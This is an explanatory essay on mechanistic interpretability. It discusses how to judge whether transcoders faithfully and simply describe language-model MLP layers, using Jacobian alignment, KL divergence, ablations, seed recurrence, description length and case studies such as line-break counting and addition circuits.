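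Finally, a perfect match may be undesirable. If the network stores its features in superposition, its Jacobian contains traces of features unrelated to the current input. Olah imagines one active feature spread over 10 neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. He expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value and nine small ones, so it responds strongly along one direction and weakly along nine others. The large value comes from the feature, and the small ones are side effects of sharing neurons.

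A transcoder that captured only the feature would then have an imperfect score. If the large singular value were 3 and the small ones were 1 each, its alignment would be $3/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.71. To raise the score, the transcoder would have to model the side effects. Nobody has measured how large these side effects are in a real layer's Jacobian, so it is hard to say what the best attainable score would be, or how much of a low score comes from the transcoder's own errors.

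It is also debatable whether side effects of superposition are part of the mechanism. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a similar problem with interference weights, which are connections between interpretable components that arise because the components share a limited space. These weights are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and an account that leaves them out is shorter and easier to follow. But the network does compute with them, and another article on the same site says the case for ignoring them "warrants serious scrutiny". The strictest reading of faithfulness would include them in the description, so Olah's willingness to leave out the small singular values involves a judgement about which parts of the computation matter.

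### Jacobian matching beyond the toy model

No one appears to have published a test of Olah's penalty on a language model by October 2026. Olah mentions in his acknowledgements that colleagues had thought a lot about how the ideas might relate to real models, but he leaves that work out of his note. In a study from October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski use Jacobian alignment to evaluate finished transcoders, but they do not train transcoders to improve it.

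The nearest published method, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains two SAEs together, one on a layer's input and one on its output, and penalises the Jacobian that connects their features. The penalty favours features for which most entries of this Jacobian are close to zero, so that each output feature depends on few input features. In effect, the method aims to find features in which the layer's own computation looks simple, rather than to train a second computation to agree with the first. It does suggest that using Jacobians in training is practical for language models, since according to a summary of the work, training the pair takes only about twice as long as training a single standard SAE, with a small loss in reconstruction quality.

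Jacobian matching may also reduce accuracy. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, a 2026 study of networks that simulate physical systems, compares matching along random directions with matching along the direction of the network's accumulated error. It describes a trade-off between accuracy on a single step and stability over many steps. If training has already brought the single-step error to a local minimum, adding any Jacobian penalty can only leave that error the same or increase it.

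The same reasoning applies to a transcoder at a minimum of its usual loss. Fine-tuning it to match the Jacobian would have to worsen its reconstruction error or sparsity, unless the change moved it to a better minimum. In the three-input example, the loss should get worse, because the true layer has more active features than the shortcut. On a language model, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a researcher who saw the loss get worse and the Jacobian match improve would need an independent test to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

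## Testing faithfulness in language models

An evaluator of a language-model transcoder has no known mechanism to compare it with, and so has to rely on several partial tests. Comparing outputs takes little compute, so it makes sense to do that before running tests that perturb the model or require training a second transcoder.

### Running the replacement in place of the original

Researchers normally measure reconstruction error one layer at a time, giving each transcoder the original model's own activations as input. In a replacement model, each transcoder instead receives input that the earlier ones helped to produce, so errors can accumulate. The 10-million-feature transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, yet its replacement model predicted a different next token from the original model on half of the test prompts.

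The KL divergence is a finer measure than agreement on the most likely token. If the original gives token $t$ a probability of $P(t)$ and the replacement gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original model's token probabilities and the replacement's is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose the original gives one token 70 per cent and another 30 per cent. A replacement that gives them 60 and 40 per cent has a KL divergence of 0.02, while one that gives them 95 and 5 per cent has a KL divergence of 0.32. Both replacements would pass a test that compares only the most probable token, because it is the same as the original's in each case.

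A replacement can do well on reconstruction and badly on KL because later layers use some parts of a layer's output more than others. For example, if a layer outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number, a replacement that outputs (10, 0) loses the only number they use, even though its squared error is about 1 per cent of the output's squared size. A replacement that outputs (4, 1) has an error of about 36 per cent but changes nothing downstream.

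Shabalin and Piotrowski found a disagreement of this kind when they compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement. They kept only the neurons with the largest activations at each token, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, this alone gave a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output. They then trained a linear map at each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a substantially higher reconstruction error. Adding a linear path from the layer's input to its output narrowed the gap in reconstruction but did not improve the KL divergence.

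Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders on every measure they tried. The two results are compatible because the earlier study set every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero and trained no correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that uncorrected neurons do worse on both measures. The strongest neurons seem to carry most of the information that later layers need, but in a form that needs some correction before the model can use it.

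Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but their comparison is less convincing as a ranking of the two tools. They trained the linear correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, while the transcoders appear not to have been tuned this way. The correction is also a large matrix absent from the original network, and it can learn to make up for missing neurons. On another measure, the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through features instead of error corrections, the public Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons at the sparsity levels researchers usually use.

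A high KL divergence is strong evidence that the replacement leaves out or distorts something the model uses, but a low one shows only that the replacement is sufficient on the text tested. Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that a network can closely match a layer's outputs without recovering all of its neurons. They took the MLP at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, and trained new MLPs of the same design to imitate it. The widest had as many neurons as the original, so a perfect copy was possible. It left only 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a close match among its weights.

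When the imitation had an eighth as many neurons as the original, its unexplained variance rose roughly sevenfold, to 15.2 per cent. The share of original neurons with a match fell to 0.9 per cent, although an imitation of that size could have matched about 12.5 per cent.

### Comparing Jacobians feature by feature

The Jacobian provides more information about how a layer produces its output. A transcoder's Jacobian, like that of a ReLU layer, is a sum of contributions from its active units. An evaluator can therefore add up the contributions from any group of features to see how much of the match with the original layer comes from that group.

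Shabalin and Piotrowski used this to separate features that resemble single neurons from all the others. The comparison takes some care because Gemma's neurons are gated. The activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the activation is roughly the product $g_i u_i$. Its gradient is then about

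$$u_i\, w^{\text{gate}}_i + g_i\, w^{\text{up}}_i$$

where the two $w$ vectors contain the weights of the two sums. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, this points along $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when the activation is positive and along $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when it is negative. A strongly active neuron therefore reads one direction when positive and another when negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units.

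They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it reads and writes nearly the same directions as one of these units, with both cosine similarities above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses). In a transcoder with 262,000 features two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9 per cent of the features passed the 0.6 threshold, but they accounted for 63.8 per cent of all feature activations. Such features are much rarer in early layers.

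At layer 22, the whole transcoder had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 with the original MLP. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Across six transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3, the other features scored around 0.1 in most layers. Since the whole transcoder scored no better than its neuron features, the other features must have added little that matched the MLP's Jacobian. They were probably also a small part of the transcoder's Jacobian, because a large unrelated part would have lowered the score.

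The square of the alignment is the share of the layer's Jacobian, measured by its squared entries, that the transcoder's Jacobian can account for when scaled optimally. An alignment of 0.3 therefore corresponds to 9 per cent, and 0.05 to 0.25 per cent. Two random matrices of this size would have an alignment far below 0.05, so the remaining features aren't complete noise.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable for a sparse tool. With only $k$ features active, the highest possible alignment is

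$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}$$

where the $\sigma$ terms are the singular values of the original Jacobian in decreasing order. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated this ceiling for each layer. They also scored the pruned neurons, using as many neurons as the transcoder had active features and no trained correction. In late layers the neurons were 0.1 to 0.2 ahead of the transcoders and most of the way to the ceiling. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain the transcoders' low scores.

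Anyone repeating this test has to account for normalisation. Gemma 3 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and at many layers a few neurons or features (fewer than ten) align with the rescaling weights. These few would dominate the score, so Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the rescaling before comparing the matrices.

The test may be somewhat unfair to features that are not neurons. A neuron-based account automatically reproduces the side effects of superposition that Olah would leave out, and we don't know how much of the gap between neurons and transcoders comes from this. This probably doesn't fully explain the scores near 0.05, because features that described real structure in the layer should together recover more of its Jacobian.

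Some features that do not match a single neuron are still easy to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the pair for 75.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 0 per cent for the best neuron. It is unclear whether the original layer detects these pairs or only the transcoder does. The results also depend on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder produced a matching example for 2.6 per cent of pairs, while one trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once did so for 21.7 per cent.

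In another case, transcoders may have clarified how the model works. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons at layer 22, each of which also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder features at that layer combine two to four neurons, and some of them respond only to red. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

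A study of line breaks shows that results can depend on how researchers select features. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and looked for features that are most active at a particular position in the line. Of the eight clearest examples at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron, though one of the seven did not resemble its neuron in its weights. With a looser filter across all 34 layers, they found 142 features with a peak, but only 27 were neuron features. Some of the others had broad peaks, so it's hard to tell how many were counting characters.

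The Jacobian test measures only the response to very small changes, with the same features active before and after. It would miss a transcoder feature that has the correct slope while active but switches on at the wrong point. Interventions might catch this error, but Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the first-order kind of faithfulness that the Jacobian measures. They also tested only one family of transcoders, so their figures may not carry over to other designs.

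### Predicting the effects of larger changes

Ameisen and colleagues made larger changes to their 18-layer model and compared the results with what their replacement predicted. One experiment tested whether the attribution graph correctly identifies the features that matter for the output. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They compared this with the feature's influence in the graph, which includes indirect paths:

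$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $A$ is a table of the absolute strengths of direct connections, scaled so that the inputs to each feature add up to 1. $A^2$ covers two-step paths, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. If feature 1 supplies half of the input to feature 2, and feature 2 supplies 40 per cent of the input to feature 3, this path adds 0.2 to the influence of feature 1 on feature 3. Influence predicted the effect of ablation better than direct connections to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

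They ran a similar test between pairs of features. To ablate a feature, they calculated the MLP outputs across a short range of layers without that feature's contribution, fixed the outputs at those values, and let the original model continue from there. They then recorded how much each later feature's activation changed, as a share of its original value. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the graph ranked every effect correctly, even if it got all the sizes wrong. It also ignores whether a feature strengthened or weakened another, because the researchers used absolute values throughout.

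Some of this agreement is close to automatic. Suppose the graph shows that feature A strengthens feature B, which strengthens feature C, which makes a token more likely. The direct effect of A on B depends on the direction that A writes, the direction that B reads, and attention patterns that the researchers hold fixed. Removing A's contribution from the model will therefore almost always weaken B, whether or not the original MLP ever computed A, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The effects on C and the final token are more informative, because the original model's MLPs have to pass the change on. The figure of 0.72 appears to cover both direct and indirect effects, and the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

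The graph can be wrong in two ways. It may show a feature having a large influence when ablating that feature has almost no effect, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. It may also show little influence for a feature that has a large effect in the model, which suggests that the graph is missing a path. Relatively few pairs of features showed either error in the three example prompts the researchers plotted.

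A broader test compared the whole replacement model with the original. The researchers used the local replacement model for a given prompt and held attention fixed in the original too, so the two models agreed exactly before any change. They then disturbed one token by pushing its activations in the direction that a feature reads, pushing them in a random direction, or changing a feature at an earlier layer. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get a vector for the effect in each model.

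One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so on average the replacement seems to get the size of the immediate effect about right and its direction partly wrong.

The errors grow over the following layers. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse and may have slightly reduced the accuracy of the direction. They still reconstructed activations better, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have chosen the largest dictionary.

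The transcoder may not be responsible for the whole mismatch. The original model recalculates its normalisation factors after a disturbance, which limits how far the activations can grow, while the local replacement model keeps the old factors. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this difference explains much of the error in size. The choice of disturbance also matters, because a random one may affect directions the model hardly uses, while one along a direction that a feature reads affects the replacement where it is most sensitive. The researchers think changing an earlier feature comes closest to what happens on ordinary text.

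These results look less encouraging than the case studies in the same work, where interventions usually had the expected effect. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, normally answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98. The last digit of 9 + 9 is 8, so it was as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers.

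The case studies also used an easier test. The researchers often changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for "the second letter is A" had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required multiplying its activation by −5. Such experiments can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but they don't show that the graph can predict the effect of changing one feature at one layer, which Ameisen and colleagues say it ideally should. And because attention stays fixed, none of these tests covers mechanisms that work by changing where the model attends.

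### Retraining from another random seed

A transcoder begins training with random weights. A feature that reflects something in the original layer, rather than those starting weights, should reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 both in the direction it reads and in the direction it writes. Coincidence can't explain such a match, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the size of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, even the best match for a random direction among a million others has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

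The table gives their results for layer 22, with transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features on each token.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Features that are both | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
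| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. At a million features, about 22,000 recurred, or roughly 2 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when positive and negative activations are counted separately. However, fewer than half of the 22,000 were neuron features, so the transcoder had not simply rediscovered the neurons. In the narrowest transcoder, more than three-quarters of the recurring features were neuron features.

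The result also depends on how the transcoder was trained. With JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each feature its own threshold, a transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they cannot yet explain the rest. Because these features recur without matching any neuron, it is hard to claim that neurons are the only stable structure a transcoder can find.

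The low numbers for the first kind of transcoder may be partly due to features that stayed close to their random starting directions. Its neuron features had moved well away from theirs, to a median cosine similarity near zero, but the median for its other features was 0.48, and many had hardly moved. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features still in use had rotated substantially. If real activations rarely vary along the leftover random part of a feature's direction, two features could have different weights but respond to almost the same text. The recurrence test may therefore undercount features that do the same job in both transcoders.

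A stable feature can still be unfaithful, since both transcoders have the same training data and loss. If a shortcut reduces the loss, both may learn it. In Olah's absolute-value experiment, the training data would contain the repeated point whatever the random seed, so the datapoint feature would probably recur. Changing the training data along with the seed would make the test stricter, because features that depend on particular repeated examples should be less likely to reappear.

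An unstable feature can also describe something real. If the layer represents a quantity along a curve, such as a character's position in a line of text, two transcoders may divide the curve at different places. Both descriptions would be reasonable, but few of their features would match. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility for their own non-recurring features but do not test it.

Researchers should also check that the two runs start from different places. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature at the reading direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with a little noise. After training, 92 per cent of features still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron's reading direction, compared with 11 per cent after an ordinary random start. Two transcoders that began this way would agree more often, but much of the agreement could come from the shared starting directions.

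### Testing on a model with known units

The tests so far compare a transcoder with a layer whose true features nobody knows. *Sparse Transformer* describes an attempt to get around this by building a small language model whose units are easier to identify. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

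$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where the TopK step keeps eight activations, so at most eight neurons contribute to the output on any token. The researchers trained 35 versions with different widths and levels of sparsity, and chose this one because it was the sparsest in which few neurons had stopped working.

They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. To measure recovery, the researchers took each neuron's output vector $v_i$, found the most similar of the vectors $r_j$ that the tool had learned, and averaged the similarities:

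$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Random vectors would score about 0.24, because some of the 8,192 candidates in 256 dimensions are bound to be fairly close by chance. Both tools therefore learned something about the neurons, and the transcoder learned considerably more.

Still, the transcoder's average cosine similarity of 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, is lower than one might expect. The transcoder had exactly the same form as the layer, so it could have represented the correct solution, and its normalised reconstruction error was only 1 per cent. The average doesn't show whether most neurons had a partial match or many had a nearly perfect match while others had none. In either case, the transcoder missed a good part of the known structure despite its low reconstruction error.

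The measure doesn't penalise extra features that match nothing, and two neurons can share the same closest match. It also compares the vectors without checking whether the matching features activate on the same words as the neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* argues that the comparison is fair to the SAE, although the layer's design might seem to favor the transcoder. Each output of the layer is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, as an SAE assumes, and the SAE is given the output it has to rebuild, whereas the transcoder has to predict that output from the layer's input. The researchers repeated the comparison with four or sixteen active features and with two other sparsity methods, so that the transcoder no longer had quite the same form as the layer. The transcoder scored higher each time, for instance 0.661 to 0.378 with four active features.

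This defence is reasonable but doesn't entirely remove the transcoder's advantage. In every version of the test, the transcoder had access to the layer's input, which determines the active neurons through a single linear step and a cutoff. The SAE had to infer the active neurons from the sum of their output vectors, and with 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, different combinations can give similar sums. The result is good evidence that access to the input helps a tool recover a sparse layer's units, but weaker evidence about how either tool would perform on an ordinary dense layer.

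Whether the neurons are a fair ground truth depends on what the ground truth is meant to describe. They are the units that the layer computes with, and *Sparse Transformer* gives evidence that they are also meaningful. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons and used it to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons from a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons recovered at least 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gave to the expected word.

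None of this rules out features spread over several neurons, since a neuron can have a good description and still be only one part of a larger unit. The paper also acknowledges that its model is too small to show much abstraction. The model's neurons mostly respond to grammatical patterns, the states of characters and simple story conventions, so a tool that recovers them might still fail on features for reasoning or general knowledge.

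A second experiment in *Sparse Transformer* shows why it is harder to choose a ground truth for ordinary models. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, and it reached a normalised error of 7.8 per cent. Each dense neuron combined the roles of many sparse ones, with about 150 sparse neurons accounting for 80 per cent of the association. One dense neuron, for example, mixed words for body parts with expressions of time.

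It isn't obvious which units a transcoder trained on this dense layer ought to find. The layer computes with its own 1,024 neurons, and only features that match those would count as neuron features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sense. But the 8,192 sparse neurons are easier to interpret, and the dense layer learned to imitate them. A transcoder that recovered the sparse neurons might explain better what the layer does, yet score worse on tests based on the dense layer's neurons.

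## Judging simplicity

A decomposition's simplicity is easier to measure than its faithfulness because researchers can measure much of it without looking at the original network. But the measures of simplicity often conflict, and scores on some of them improve with changes that make a decomposition less faithful.

### What can be counted

L0 is the number of features a reader must consider to explain an average input, while dictionary size is the number they might need to learn to explain any input. The number of connections between features also matters. Two layers with 16,384 features each have about 268 million possible connections between them, and two layers with 1,048,576 each have about 1.1 trillion. An attribution graph keeps only the connections that matter on one prompt, and is easier to follow when its paths are short.

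Reducing one of these counts often increases another. With fewer active features, a dictionary usually has to be larger to keep the same reconstruction error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a measure that takes both into account. Imagine sending a token's feature activations to someone who already has the dictionary. The description length is the number of bits in the message, which is at most about

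$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of each active feature. The other $\log_2 D$ bits identify the feature.

Describing a token with 40 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 40 × (8 + 14) = 880 bits, with 8 bits for each feature's strength and 14 to identify the feature. Using 20 active features from a dictionary of 1,048,576 takes 20 × (8 + 20) = 560 bits. The second description is more than a third shorter, but its dictionary is 64 times larger.

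The full definition also includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the dictionary is sent only once, so its size matters little with enough data. Suppose each feature's direction consists of 2,560 numbers of 8 bits each. The larger dictionary then takes an extra 21 billion bits to send, and a saving of 320 bits per token makes up for this after 66 million tokens. A computer can easily process that much text, but a person also has to understand the features. At one minute per feature, the smaller dictionary would take about 270 hours to read and the larger one almost nine years of full-time work.

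Description length is still a better guide than L0 alone, because it discourages extreme sparsity. A dictionary could reach an L0 of 1 by having a separate feature for every possible input, which would explain nothing. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits per token for a typical SAE and 5,376 bits for sending the 768 activations directly. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, which seems to be a mistake, since their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is the shortest with either figure, though it is the only one of the three that loses information.

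They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, comparing different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity at the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while the densest learned dots and small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, but handwriting is an easy case because we already know that digits consist of strokes.

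A short message may still be hard to understand, as anyone who has opened a compressed file in a text editor will know. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. Neither this requirement nor the bit count involves a comparison with the network's own computation. (Whether a shorter account is also more likely to be true is a separate argument.)

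### Features on a curve or a surface

Counting features works poorly when the network represents a continuous quantity. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary approximates it with $N$ evenly spaced fixed directions, one of which is active at a time. The point is never more than an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest direction, so the largest possible error is

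$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right)$$

This is 0.39 for 8 directions and 0.049 for 64, whereas a single angle would describe the point exactly. Surfaces need even more features, because making the grid eight times finer in each of two independent angles takes 64 times as many.

The number of bits per token hardly reflects this clutter. Identifying one of 64 directions takes 6 bits, and so does giving the angle to the same accuracy. The difference is in the dictionary, which has 64 separate entries, and a reader would have to work out that they belong together and in what order.

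The clutter can also make a transcoder unfaithful. Suppose an MLP passes the point on unchanged, while a transcoder outputs the nearest of the 64 directions. If the time changes slightly, the MLP's output changes too, but the transcoder's output stays constant until another direction becomes the nearest, and then it jumps by 0.098. More directions would make the jumps smaller, but the output would still be constant between them. The transcoder's reconstruction error could therefore approach zero without any improvement in its Jacobian.

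Overlapping features reduce the problem. If two neighbouring features can be active together, mixing them can produce any point on the straight line between their directions. With 8 directions, the error is then at most $1 - \cos(\pi/8)$, or 0.076. Matching this with only one feature active at a time would take 42 directions. The output also moves at roughly the right speed as the time changes. But the L0 is now about 2 instead of 1, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest L0 would choose the less faithful one.

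*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) reports overlapping features like these in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to learn how long each token is and keep a running count. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three are active at a time.

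The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variance. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Each feature covers a wide range of counts, but this may not lose much information, because the model's own count is imprecise. Probes trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

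Gurnee and colleagues used interventions to show that the model uses this representation. When they ablated the part of the activations that contains the curve, predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average activation for a line's actual count with the average for a different count also changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve makes the next step easier to describe. The model compares the current count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Described with features, this single rotation becomes many connections between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity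 tax".

They don't conclude that researchers should abandon features. They had first tried to study the task without features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The features in an attribution graph led them to the curve. A geometric description also takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to produce for a concept less familiar than a character count.

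### Addition as a disputed case

Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders describe addition with "lookup table" features such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Covering every ordered pair of final digits would take 100 such features. They consider this description accurate in a sense but inefficient, and say it misses important structure, because other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically so that a simple transformation can add them.

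*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), for example, describes numbers as points on a helix. The helix fitted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B less well, and the paper suggests that this model may use a different algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama in more detail and found a geometric method based on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $360n/T$ degrees, so every number ending in 5 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 10.

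They traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. The neurons form a separate group for each period, and each group's combined output points to the angle of the sum. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

Llama uses the same neurons for questions such as "Which month is six months after August?" It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. A lookup table would need either separate entries for months, weekdays and hours or some way to share entries among them.

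The geometric account is incomplete. To steer the model's answers by changing the angles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the new signals ten times as strong as the originals. Some of the neurons also look a little like entries in a lookup table. When the model works with hours, for example, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for a starting hour divisible by five and the other for an offset of 1, 6, 11 and so on. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in a closely related Llama model as a collection of heuristics, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes it as digit-by-digit rules, with one neuron responding when the result ends in 6. These accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms, since a neuron that follows a circle with period 10 also responds to particular final digits.

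Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what transcoders learn from this layer. They selected the features that write into the part of the activations where Feucht and colleagues had found the answer. Three transcoders had 50, 48 and 87 such features. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features in the third transcoder from the MLP's output cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Zeroing the 28 neurons had cut it to 23.6 per cent.

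This ablation tests what later layers use, not how the MLP works. The researchers had also selected the features because they write to an important place. The features' resemblance to the neurons is better evidence of faithfulness. Sixty-three of the 87 features write in nearly the same direction as a neuron, and their activity across pairs of numbers is usually similar to that neuron's.

The other 24 features are harder to explain. Only ten of them were active on the addition problems, and removing just the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that they are artefacts of incomplete training. But accuracy was 75.2 per cent after removing only the 63 neuron-like features, compared with 30.6 per cent after removing all 87. Perhaps the 24 partly duplicate the others, which would make them redundant while the others are present but still affect accuracy once the others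 are removed.

The neurons are simpler than the 87 features, but the gap is smaller than it looks because each gated neuron should count as two units, for a total of up to 56. The other two transcoders had fewer than 56 features. This comparison doesn't show whether the lookup features of Lindsey and colleagues are unfaithful or just cluttered, because those features came from a different model and nobody has compared them with that model's neurons in this way.

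### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This can be useful if the distinctions between the narrower features matter. But Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts, which Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a waste of dictionary space.

The simplest example has two properties, A and B, which can occur separately or together. A dictionary can have one feature for each property and activate both when A and B occur together. Or it can have three features: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has a lower L0 because it never activates more than one feature at a time.

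Description length doesn't always favour the second dictionary. If a feature is active with probability $p$, reporting whether it is active takes an average of $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The table gives the results when A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs.

| | A and B are unrelated | A and B usually occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with both | 1% | 8% |
| L0 with two features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
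| L0 with three features | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Description length with two features | 0.94 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Description length with three features | 0.95 bits | 0.69 bits |

Splitting the features is slightly wasteful if A and B are unrelated, but worthwhile if they usually occur together. A sparsity penalty would favour splitting in both cases.

Splitting always adds features, so it can make a dictionary less simple, but it can also make a transcoder less faithful. Suppose a layer passes on A and B separately, and both have strength 1. If A drops to 0.5, the layer outputs (0.5, 1). A transcoder with one feature for the combination, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, which writes (1, 1), outputs (0.5, 0.5) instead. The datapoint feature in Olah's experiment makes the same kind of mistake, because it also replaces several features with one.

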